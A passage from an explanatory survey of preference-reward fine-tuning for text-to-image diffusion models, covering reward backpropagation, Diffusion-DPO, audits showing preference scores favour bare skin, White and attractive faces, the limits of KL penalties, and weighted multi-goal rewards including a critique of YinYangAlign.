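A reward model is a neural network, so a computer can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change the score. Backpropagation extends this calculation to the generator's weights, showing how to adjust each one to raise the score. Xu and colleagues used this in a method called ReFL, but backpropagated through only one denoising step, picked at random from the last part of a 40-step process. They chose a late step because before about step 30, ImageReward's scores couldn't reliably separate pictures that would turn out well from those that wouldn't.

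*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to the whole sampler with a method called AlignProp. Ordinary training of Stable Diffusion on one picture at a time took about 20 gigabytes of memory, and storing the intermediate results of every denoising step would have taken about a terabyte. AlignProp reduced this to 15 gigabytes by training small added matrices with 800,000 weights instead of the model's 800 million, and by recalculating most intermediate results when needed.

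Full backpropagation then optimized the reward too aggressively, and within two training epochs the generator was making the same image for every prompt. Instead of adding a KL penalty to prevent this, AlignProp randomly varies how many denoising steps the gradient passes through. The paper reports that, with this change, AlignProp reached higher rewards in fewer training steps than reinforcement learning, and that people preferred its images. The method requires a differentiable reward, so it can't use a program that only returns "pass" or "fail", which provides no gradient.

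### Diffusion-DPO: training on the comparisons themselves

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without a separate reward model. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for language models, and its derivation begins with the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, $p^{*} = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

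$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^{*}(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of the generator that would be optimal for it. The awkward term is $Z(c)$, an average over every possible image, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(c)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the generator under training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^{*}$ gives the probability that this generator implies for each recorded choice. The DPO loss, as Liu and colleagues set it out, is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

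$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{+}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^{+}\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^{-}\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^{-}\mid c)}\right)$$

Here $x^{+}$ is the preferred image and $x^{-}$ the rejected one. At the start of training, the two models are the same, both ratios are 1, and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If β = 1 and training makes the preferred image twice as probable as before and the rejected image half as probable, the implied chance of the recorded choice rises to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

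The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred image is relative to the rejected one. If the preferred image becomes half as probable and the rejected one an eighth as probable, the loss falls by exactly as much as if the preferred image had become four times as probable and the rejected one had stayed the same. When both become less probable, the lost probability can go to images that nobody has compared.

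Language models can supply the probabilities in this formula by multiplying the probabilities of successive words. Diffusion models can't supply them for finished images, so Diffusion-DPO has to approximate them. The natural substitute is the denoising error from pretraining, which Prabhudesai and colleagues describe as a reweighted form of a lower bound on the log-probability. Add noise to an image, and let $d(x)$ be the new network's squared error in predicting that noise minus the reference network's. With $k$ standing for the weighting of the noise levels, the loss becomes

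$$-\log\sigma\big(-\beta k\,[\,d(x^{+})-d(x^{-})\,]\big)$$

averaged over noise levels and draws of noise. It falls when the new network gets better at denoising the preferred image, or worse at denoising the rejected one, relative to the reference network. The approximation isn't guaranteed to be close. A lower bound may be tight for one image and loose for another, so the difference between two bounds can misstate the difference between the log-probabilities.

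DPO also depends on which images are in its dataset. The second version of Pick-a-Pic has 851,293 pairs, and *FestDPO* (2026) lists their sources as Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. A much better generator would seldom produce such images, so comparisons between them may give little information about its faults. Liu and colleagues list overfitting to the fixed dataset among DPO's limitations.

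### From early results to current practice

Early results showed that a learned score could match human judgement better than the standard measures did. When Xu and colleagues ranked six generators, ImageReward put them in the same order, while the usual score for distance from real images had almost no correlation with their ranking (0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, the sample was small, and the researchers who ranked the generators had also built ImageReward. Kirstain and colleagues generated several candidates per prompt, without retraining the generator, and kept the one with the highest PickScore. Human raters preferred it to the generator's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

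Developers soon applied these methods to large generators. According to Liu and colleagues, the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 used Diffusion-DPO on their large base models, which outperformed DALL·E 3 on GenEval, an automatic test of whether the requested objects appear. Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture, so DPO alone doesn't explain the result. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that Flow-GRPO then raised accuracy on GenEval from 63% to 95%, and accuracy at drawing written characters from 59% to 92%. A program can check both goals, so these gains are stronger evidence for the optimiser than for learning from preferences.

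The scale of this work has grown considerably. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to about 5 million votes from Arena Intelligence, where most of them work. The company's public leaderboard ranks generators by people's votes between pairs of images. The votes used for the model were cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. The reward model is built on a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters. Their experiments also use PickScore, which dates from 2023.

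The optimisation used DiffusionNFT, a form of reinforcement learning that avoids working backwards through the sampler. It generates images, scores them, adds noise to them again and trains the network to remove that noise, as in pretraining. This training moves the network's predictions towards high-scoring images and away from low-scoring ones.

The open generator FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on the leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, that means voters would prefer the tuned version about 60% of the time. A stronger generator, Ideogram-4, gained about 20 points, so voters would prefer its tuned version about 53% of the time, and that version's score had a margin of error of 13 points. Ban and colleagues combined the preference score with written checks, so the gains don't show how much each contributed. The results are good evidence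 that Arena's voters prefer the tuned generators, but weaker evidence about other people, because the training and test votes came from the same website.

### What the design buys

Learning from people's choices meets all three tests of feasibility, and nobody has to define a good picture. A reward model scores an image for a given prompt, and ranking images by this score can agree with people's choices about as often as people agree with each other. Reinforcement learning and backpropagation can both train a generator to raise the score, and DPO can train it on the same choices without computing a score.

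The time and computing required are also manageable. Xu and colleagues collected their rankings in two months, and Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in under an hour on eight graphics processors. Much of the remaining work is generating images to score. In the *SPROUT* experiments, generating and scoring images took more than half of each training round.

People still have to make decisions about the goal, but these are smaller and easier. Wu and colleagues had to decide whether a clean image of a cat with the wrong ears is better than a blurred one with horns, but they didn't need a theory of beauty. Learned scores are least reliable on the optimisation test. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference score alone, the score kept rising, but the quality of the pictures soon levelled off and then declined.

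## What preference scores reward besides quality

A learned score predicts people's choices, and an optimiser will increase anything in a picture that raises the score. Since late 2025, four groups of researchers have audited the common scores and found that various scores also rise with bare skin, White faces, good looks and cheerful expressions, sometimes when the prompt asks for the opposite.

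### Rising scores and worse pictures

Over-optimisation can make images stop matching the prompt or make them all look alike. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls these faults semantic collapse and diversity collapse. Researchers usually check for them with metrics that were not used in training. For example, *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) trains on an aesthetic score, then checks the fit to the prompt with two other scores and variety with a measure of how different two images look.

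Such checks can miss a fault the scores share. According to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on one reward tends to raise closely related scores and lower those that capture something else. A reward for recognisable objects raised another object-based score but not the scores for colour and visual appeal. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines reward hacking more strictly, as scores rising while people judge the images to be worse, which software alone can't establish.

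Some failures of preference scores are obvious without a panel of judges. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted 5,000 pictures to raise their score on HPSv2.1, a version of the Human Preference Score. The average score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. A separate model that rates attractiveness from 0 to 1 gave the faces 0.15 before the adjustment and 0.87 after it. HPSv2.1 is supposed to measure how well a picture fits the prompt as well as its visual appeal, yet it scored the pictures higher when they showed the opposite of what the prompt requested. The attractiveness model is imperfect (it matched human labels on 81% of test photographs), but its errors are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

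Group relative policy optimisation can make the problem worse because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.280, 0.281, 0.281 and 0.282 produce exactly the same advantages as the earlier example's 2, 4, 4 and 6, although differences that small may be noise. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) reports that HPSv2.1 and CLIP do give nearly equal scores to pictures from one prompt, so tiny, spurious differences drive most of the training.

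In a toy experiment in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), the method with the highest reward produced the least variety, but this loss isn't inevitable. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) describes a trained optimiser that adjusts the starting noise. After 800 training steps, it had kept nearly all of the original variety and improved two automatic measures of image quality, though neither measure is designed to detect a change in who appears in the pictures.

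### Bare skin and White faces

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined what else changes in a picture when software raises its score. Their method, ReNO, leaves the generator's weights alone and adjusts the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which the picture starts. Each step moves the noise in the direction that increases

$$K(\varepsilon)+w\,r\big(G(\varepsilon,c),\,c\big)$$

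$G(\varepsilon,c)$ is the picture the generator makes from the noise and the prompt, $w$ is the weight on the reward, and $K$ is a term that keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise. After 100 steps, the same generator and prompt produce a higher-scoring picture, which the researchers can compare with the original.

In one experiment, researchers wrote prompts for full-body photographs of men and women of various races in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier sorted the pictures into four levels of sexual content, and the researchers flagged every picture above the lowest level. When they raised PickScore, the flagged share rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects. The share of the body showing bare skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had the largest effect of the scores they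 tried.

The race experiment needed more preparation. Generators seldom draw a Black woman for "a photo of a doctor", so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would produce one. They did the same for other groups and for 15 occupations. Then they raised the preference score with a prompt that mentioned neither race nor sex. They labelled the faces with CLIP, using much the same method as Bianchi and colleagues.

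Under both HPS and ImageReward, more than 80% of the Black subjects ended up labeled White. Of the non-White subjects, 89.2% became White under HPS, 76.1% under ImageReward and 36.2% under CLIP, while the great majority of White subjects stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of the female subjects to male.

The drift towards White faces depends on whether the method raises or lowers the score. Abdel Magid and colleagues also ran the method in reverse, to lower the score. Non-White subjects then kept their labels more often, and with HPS and ImageReward some subjects of other races became Black. The generator's default, which is generally a White face, may still account for part of the drift, because if the starting noise was unusual, almost any adjustment could let the generator fall back on that default.

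They next scored existing sets of pictures of people who differ in little besides race and sex. Male faces tended to score higher for occupations in which most American workers are men, and female faces for those in which most are women. Male faces also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female occupations, but female faces did not score higher for mostly male ones. The gaps were smaller in pictures with uniforms and workplaces, where the score could depend on more than a face.

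When preference scores are linked to employment statistics, using them as a reward leads a generator to exaggerate those statistics rather than match them. Even if the generator already matches the workforce, a difference in reward would push it past those proportions, as with the white doctors in the earlier example.

These results come from one optimisation method and three small generators that make a picture in a single step, and the researchers acknowledge that such generators have biases of their own. Classifiers supplied all the labels. The race labels came from CLIP, which is also one of the scores being tested and the starting point for two others, so the labels may share those scores' faults. What counts as sexual content also varies between cultures. The percentages therefore don't reliably estimate what a commercial service would produce, but they are good evidence that these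 scores depend on more than quality.

### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues studied human choices, which preference scores are trained on. They recruited 51 people online, asked each to rank 20 sets of four faces, and kept the answers of 47. Participants believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. The researchers asked some participants to rank by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards everyone rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

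The analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, so generation errors could not explain the choice between them. Under both instructions, participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The effect was stronger under the aesthetic wording, and chance alone would produce such a difference about 3 times in 100. The sample is small, and because people rated attractiveness after ranking, some may have adjusted their ratings to match their rankings. The result still matters for image generators because the raters for HPS v2 were told to rank by aesthetic appeal.

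To estimate the effect on public leaderboards, the researchers simulated 10,000 contests from these rankings. They matched unattractive real photographs (average rating 34) against attractive generated faces (average 68). The generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive by 10 rating points, they led by 12 Elo points. The researchers chose these match-ups to show that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, so the 124 points don't measure the distortion in any existing one.

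They then tested whether the scores showed the same tendency. They used software to alter 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs, producing 16,000 pictures, and correlated the strength of each alteration with the score. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another preference model called MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30, and the correlation disappeared when each picture had a detailed caption. It was not among the five strongest for CLIP or for an aesthetic predictor, neither of which was trained on comparisons of this kind. An alteration can change more than the named attribute, but HPSv3 scores also had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness in two sets of real photographs.

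This evidence covers training as well as adjustments to noise, so part of it fills a gap in the audit by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Mannering and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a celebrity-face generator on PickScore. In both models, average attractiveness rose over three rounds of training, and the faces became younger and more often female. The celebrity-face generator also turned many non-White faces White.

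They tried two remedies. The change of wording reduced the tendency in raters but did not remove it. For scores that already exist, they replaced the score $S$ with $\hat S = S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$, where $A$ is the predicted attractiveness of the face and the two constants come from a fit. ($\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ have nothing to do with the KL penalty's β.) The fit minimises

$$\|S-\hat S\|^2+\lambda\, I(A;\hat S)$$

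The first term keeps the new score near the old one. The second, weighted by λ, is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are independent. The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures and tested them on 9,000 more. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

The correction takes few resources, but it needs a model that rates people's attractiveness, and it inherits that model's biases. The test also covered only finished pictures. Training a generator to maximise the corrected score could still favour faces that the attractiveness model rates wrongly, so the correlation might not stay low.

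### Pictures that are meant to be ugly

Scores can also work against a user who deliberately wants something unpleasant, such as a satirical cartoon or a bleak, badly lit photograph. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request two to four qualities that raters normally mark down, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. Each generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model picked the picture that better fitted the rewritten prompt, and its choices agreed well with those of human judges. The researchers then gave the scoring models both pictures and the rewritten prompt to see which picture scored higher.

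| Scoring model | Correlation with attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) | Higher score for the picture that fits the rewritten prompt (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Outside the top five attributes | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 76.2% |
| MPS | 0.49 | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 scored below the 50% expected by chance. CLIP did best of the models in the table, and BLIP, another model for matching pictures to text, reached 96.5% without preference training. Developers made several of the preference models by fine-tuning CLIP or BLIP, so an existing ability to recognise the right picture became weaker during preference training. The two columns rank the models differently, which suggests that no single fault explains both results.

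In a narrower test, researchers generated happy faces and edited only the expression to look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP. The figures were 32% and 79% for fear, and 44% and 95% for sadness.

Generators trained on such scores show the same tendencies. DanceFlux is the generator Flux Dev, further trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than the picture it made from the plain caption. On a 0-to-1 measure of whether a face showed the requested emotion, DanceFlux scored 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.51 for Flux Dev, and 0.61 for happiness, compared with 0.50.

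Guo and colleagues conclude that tuning to an average taste takes control away from users with other tastes. Their results also show that preference tuning doesn't always have this effect. Flux Krea, which its makers tuned to their own taste rather than an average, followed the rewritten prompts better than the other Flux models, and a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore did not follow them significantly less often. The harm depends on which preferences the score reflects and how strongly the model is optimized for it.

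### From people's choices to finished videos

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, traced social bias from raters' choices to preference scores and then to a video generator. The same scores are used for still images. They began with the comparisons behind HPS v2 and Pick-a-Pic in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman. In the HPS data, raters chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

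Next, the researchers generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, and scored them against prompts that did not mention sex. They fine-tuned the same video model with each score, and used three vision-language models to classify the sex of the person in each video. The baseline generated men in about 90% of videos when the prompt gave an ethnic group but no sex.

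| Reward used for tuning | Men's average score minus women's, in standard deviations | Men in the videos after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| Trained on choices that always favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained on choices that always favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

(The shares of men are converted from a bias index that Cai and colleagues report.) In every row, the tuned model moved in the direction the score favours. The size of the gap predicts how far it moved less well, since HPSv2.1 moved the videos further than a reward with a much larger gap in women's favour.

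The bottom two rows come from reward models that the researchers deliberately biased. They built 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each showing a man and a woman of the same ethnic group doing the same thing, and trained one model on labels that always preferred the man and another on labels that always preferred the woman. The two models gave the same pictures opposite scores, and the resulting videos shifted in opposite directions.

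Tuning changed the portrayal of race less. The chance that two randomly chosen videos of the same activity showed people from different ethnic groups was 14% before tuning, 13% after tuning on HPSv2.0, 10% on HPSv2.1 and 15% on PickScore. Tuning also made the portrayals more consistent. With HPSv2.0, a person's apparent sex stayed the same in every sampled frame of 98% of videos, up from 89%. This is a technical improvement, but it also gives a biased set of videos fewer visible faults.

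### Preferences, gaps and errors

These findings have three possible explanations, and each would call for a different response. Raters may really prefer what the score rewards. The comparisons may lack the examples a reward model needs to learn raters' preferences more accurately. Or the reward model may mispredict raters' choices even where the data is good enough to predict them correctly.

Attractiveness is the best-supported case of a real preference, because people showed it directly when they ranked real photographs. Of the five preference models, ImageReward has the weakest correlation with attractiveness. Its annotators had instructions about fidelity and harmlessness, so this result is consistent with the effect of instruction wording. If the preference is real, a more accurate reward model won't remove it and may reproduce it more faithfully. Whether a generator should satisfy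 it is an ethical question.

The experiment with reversed labels shows that choices alone can push a score in either direction. It doesn't show that raters' choices caused the bias in the published scores, since real raters don't choose men every time. HPSv2.0 provides stronger evidence that they did. It was fine-tuned from CLIP, which scored women slightly higher. After training on data in which raters leaned towards men, it scored men higher by 0.60 standard deviations.

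Gaps in the data probably explain some of the trouble with unattractive pictures. Guo and colleagues point out that HPSv3 was trained only on pairs for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes noise, but it also removes pairs on which tastes differ, which are likely to include unconventional pictures. Sexual images in the data may explain the problem with sexual content. Abdel Magid and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found child sexual abuse material in Pick-a-Pic, so the dataset's filters did not keep out even the worst sexual images. The audit makes a link between PickScore and bare skin less surprising, but it doesn't prove that users preferred pictures showing bare skin when they had asked for someone on a bike.

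Other biases may predate the preference data. CLIP was trained on images and captions from the internet, not on preferences, and raising its score still turned 36% of non-White subjects White. Better comparisons between generated images would therefore not necessarily correct this bias.

The emotion test is the clearest sign of error in a reward model. Annotators for HPSv3 had to consider the match to the prompt, so they are unlikely to have chosen a happy face over an angry one four times out of five when the prompt asked for anger. The findings on race may also partly reflect model error. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked White faces highest, but in tests by Cai and colleagues, which used full scenes from a different generator, HPSv2.0 gave White people slightly less than an equal share of preference. If raters generally preferred White faces, that preference should have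 appeared in both sets of tests.

Researchers could settle many of these cases by showing people the prompt with the pictures from before and after optimisation and asking which they would choose. If people choose the later picture, the score has predicted their choice correctly. The four audits rely mainly on software to judge what changed, so they don't establish whether people would prefer the later pictures when the changes involve sexual content or race.

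### Why a stronger KL penalty is only a partial remedy

The standard reply to over-optimisation is to raise β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. This does limit drift. For two kinds of picture, A and B, the formula for $p^{*}$ gives

$$\log\frac{p^{*}(A)}{p^{*}(B)}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}+\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

The last term is the effect of the reward, and it shrinks as β grows. What remains is the reference model's own ratio. Suppose the reference model draws men in 90% of its pictures, like the video model above, and the reward differs only by sex:

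| Reward | Men at β = 0.2 | Men at β = 1 | Men at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher for men by 0.5 | 99.1% | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| Equal | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Higher for women by 0.5 | 42.5% | 84.5% | 89.5% |

A strong penalty limits a reward that would correct the imbalance as much as one that would worsen it. In the middle row, a neutral reward leaves the share of men at 90% at every value of β. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the existing imbalance, although by the formula it would only preserve it.

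Raising β also weakens the effect of every other difference in reward. If sharper pictures also score 0.5 higher, a β of 10 removes nearly all of that benefit along with the bias. The penalty measures only how far the distribution has moved, so it limits improvements and biases alike. A developer who wants sharper pictures without changing who appears in them has to alter the reward, as Mannering and colleagues tried to do for attractiveness.

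The reference model may also have been tuned on preference scores already. Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation of 18 open generators on a public leaderboard and found that 10 had been preference-tuned, 3 had not and 5 were unclear. A developer who starts from one of those 10 and adds a KL penalty protects whatever the earlier score rewarded.

The ReNO experiments involve no KL penalty, but they raise a related doubt about how much staying close to the original generator helps. The generators' weights never changed, and the term $K$ discouraged unusual noise, yet most non-White subjects still became White under HPS and ImageReward. The original generator could make every picture produced during the optimization. If it already draws mostly White doctors, staying close to it does little to prevent a drift towards them.

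The evidence for the penalty's limits is mostly mathematical, since the main experiments in these audits don't vary β. Real training also only approximates the formula, so it would not reproduce the exact percentages in the table, but the general argument doesn't depend on them. Moving from 90% men to 50% requires a reward that is higher for women by β × log 9, or about 2.2β. A developer can calculate this only after measuring the reference model's share of men and choosing a target proportion.

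## Adding several goals together with weights

The objectives described so far raise a single reward, but developers usually want several things at once, such as pictures that fit the prompt, look good and demean nobody. The simplest approach is to give each goal its own reward and add them up:

$$R(x,c)=\sum_m w_m\,r_m(x,c)$$

The weights $w_m$ are zero or more and usually sum to one. In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) call using a weighted sum the prevailing practice when several criteria matter. Everything in the earlier sections then applies with the weighted sum $R$ in place of $r$, and choosing the weights means deciding which goals matter more.

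### A weight is an exchange rate

With two goals, gaining one point on the first makes up for losing $w_1/w_2$ points on the second. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, this ratio is 4, so the weighted sum still rises if a picture gains 1 point on the first goal and loses 3.9 on the second.

This exchange rate depends on the units of the scores. Suppose a developer scores fit to the prompt from 0 to 1 and beauty from 1 to 10, and gives each a weight of 0.5. One extra point of beauty then makes up for a complete failure to match the prompt. If a colleague divides the beauty scores by 10 but keeps the same weights, the same improvement in beauty makes up for only a tenth of the range of prompt fit.

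Golan and colleagues warn that rewards with large values or a large spread can dominate training in this way. They therefore standardise each reward separately within the group of pictures generated for one prompt, as in group relative policy optimisation, and then apply the weights. Multiplying a score by 10 then has no effect, but the exchange rate now depends on how much the generator's own pictures vary. If the first score has a standard deviation of 0.2 within the group and the second 0.05, equal weights make one point on the second goal worth four on the first. For another prompt, the spreads and the exchange rate could be reversed. As with a single reward, standardising also magnifies tiny differences, such as those between almost equally harmless pictures.

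### Compromises that no weighting selects

An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome is better on one goal without being worse on another. The set of all such outcomes is the Pareto frontier. If every weight is positive, the outcome with the highest weighted sum is always on the frontier, because any outcome that was better on one goal and no worse on the others would have a higher sum. But some outcomes on the frontier don't have the highest sum under any choice of weights.

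In this example, a prompt has three possible pictures. The two goals are fit to the prompt, which has weight $w$, and respect for the people shown.

| Picture | Fit to the prompt | Respect | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ |

All three pictures are Pareto-optimal, since switching from any one to another lowers the score on at least one goal. But $w$ and $1-w$ add up to one, so one of them is always at least 0.5, and the weighted sum never selects picture B. If B had scored 0.55 on both goals, any $w$ between 0.45 and 0.55 would have selected it. A weighted sum selects a compromise only when its scores lie beyond the straight line between the extremes.

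A KL penalty can't raise B's share above its share under the reference model, whatever the weights. If the three pictures are equally common under the reference model and the weights are equal, B's share falls from 33% to 32% at β = 1, to 23% at β = 0.1 and to 0.3% at β = 0.01.

Averaging scores over many pictures hides failures on individual ones. A generator that draws A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both goals, although every picture it draws fails completely on one of them. A generator that always draws B averages only 0.45 on both. Golan and colleagues, like most researchers who train generators on several rewards, define Pareto-optimality by such averages. By that definition, the generator that always draws B isn't on the frontier, although B is when pictures are compared individually.

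Whether that matters depends on the goals. If they are photographic realism and the look of a pencil sketch, users may prefer half the pictures in each style to pictures that blend the two poorly. Demeaning pictures are different, because sending a respectful picture to one user doesn't help a person demeaned in another picture. For such goals, the developer should combine the scores for each picture before averaging, using a method that doesn't let a high score on one goal make up for a low score on the other. If each picture is scored by its worse goal, A and C get 0 and B gets 0.45, so B wins. Setting a minimum score for each goal, which is a limit rather than a weight, would have the same effect here.

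### YinYangAlign's six tensions

Das, Narsupalli and colleagues (2025) made one of the fullest attempts to combine technical and ethical goals in a single objective. In *ŸINŸANG-ALIGN*, they present a benchmark, YinYangAlign, built around six pairs of conflicting goals, and a training method called Contradictory Alignment Optimization (CAO).

| Goal | Opposing goal | How the first goal is measured |
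|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the prompt | Artistic freedom | Closeness of the encoded prompt to the encoded picture |
| Visual realism | Artistic freedom | No formula given |
| Verifiability | Artistic freedom | Similarity to pictures found by Google Image Search |
| Cultural sensitivity | Artistic freedom | Match to detailed prompts that a language model writes about the culture |
| Emotional impact | Neutrality | Strength of the strongest emotion that software detects |
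| Originality | Referentiality (borrowing from existing styles) | Difference from the most similar works in art databases |

Artistic freedom is itself a weighted sum. It gives a weight of 0.5 to the difference in style from a baseline picture, 0.3 to the distance from the prompt and 0.2 to the difference in content from the baseline.

For each pair $a$, CAO blends the two measures with a mixing weight $\alpha_a$, and a second set of weights, $\omega_a$, adds up the six pairs:

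$$f_a(I)=\alpha_a L_p(I)+(1-\alpha_a)L_q(I),\qquad S(I)=\sum_{a=1}^{6}\omega_a f_a(I)$$

Here $I$ is a picture, and $L_p$ and $L_q$ are the measures for the two sides.

Equal weights favor artistic freedom in this formula because it appears in four of the six pairs. If every α is 0.5 and every ω is 1/6, artistic freedom receives a third of the total weight and cultural sensitivity a twelfth. Differences in scale add to this imbalance, since Das and colleagues give artistic freedom a range of 0 to 2 and faithfulness a range of 0 to 1.

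The paper's example shows that such details can change the ranking. For a portrait of Albert Einstein, one picture labelled "chosen" scored 0.95 for faithfulness and 0.80 for artistic freedom, while one labelled "rejected" scored 0.63 and 1.06. The blended score ranks the chosen picture first only if α is above 0.45. Halving the artistic scores to put both measures on the same scale lowers that threshold to 0.29. At α = 0.4, the choice of units alone therefore determines which portrait ranks first.

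Two of the pairs can't produce a compromise at all. Neutrality is defined as 1 minus the strength of the strongest emotion, $e$, so the blend is

$$\alpha e+(1-\alpha)(1-e)=(1-\alpha)+(2\alpha-1)\,e$$

This is a straight line in $e$. The most emotional picture scores highest when α is above 0.5, and the least emotional one does when α is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, where Das and colleagues start training, every picture scores 0.5, so the pair provides no signal. Their usual setting for this pair is 0.3, which ranks the least emotional of five pictures for the prompt "A post-disaster scene" first and the most emotional last. A moderately emotional picture can rank first only if it does well enough on another goal. Originality and referentiality also add up to one, so they behave the same way.

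### From scores to a training loss

CAO turns these scores into preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula. For a preferred picture $I_i$ and a rejected picture $I_j$, the probability of the recorded choice under pair $a$ is $P^a_{ij}=\sigma\big(f_a(I_i)-f_a(I_j)\big)$. A similar probability, $P^S_{ij}$, uses the combined score $S$. The full loss is

$$-\sum_a\sum_{(i,j)}\log P^a_{ij}\;-\;\kappa\sum_{(i,j)}\log P^S_{ij}\;+\;\sum_a\tau_a\mathcal{R}_a$$

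The first part fits each pair of goals separately, the second fits the total, and κ sets the balance between them. The last part is a regulariser, meant to stop training from overfitting to any one goal.

The signs in these formulas conflict. Das and colleagues call $L_p$ and $L_q$ losses, which training should lower, but the preference terms favour the picture with the higher $f_a$. This works for artistic freedom, where a higher number means more freedom. For verifiability, the formula is 1 minus the similarity to real pictures, so a higher number means a less verifiable picture. The appendix likewise defines the loss for cultural sensitivity as 1 minus the match to the culture. Taken literally, the preference terms would favour pictures that are harder to verify and fit the culture worse. Another version of the objective in the same paper adds up the $f_a$ directly, so lowering that total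 would reduce artistic freedom. The code may still use consistent signs.

CAO's preference terms also leave out the generator, unlike the DPO loss. They depend only on the scores of two pictures, so if those pictures come from a stored dataset, changing the network can't change the scores. The appendix takes derivatives of $f_a$ with respect to the network's parameters but doesn't explain how the scores depend on those parameters.

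Das and colleagues describe the regulariser as a Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. Their formula instead averages the distance over all pairs of points. For two identical distributions, each split evenly between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is 0 but their formula gives 0.5.

The most distinctive part of CAO is the "synergy Jacobian", which is meant to handle updates that help one goal and harm another. It is the list of derivatives $J_S=\partial S/\partial\theta$, which measure how a small change to each network parameter affects the combined score $S$. The main update rule subtracts a multiple of $J_S$ from the ordinary training step. But $S$ is a weighted sum, so its derivative is the same weighted sum of the goals' derivatives. Subtracting a fixed multiple of it changes how strongly each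 goal counts without detecting whether two goals conflict. In a second rule, given in the appendix, $J_S$ is a table with a row for each parameter and a column for each of the six pairs of goals. The rule multiplies this table by a list with one entry per parameter, which is possible only if the network has exactly six parameters.

### What two of the ethical measures reward

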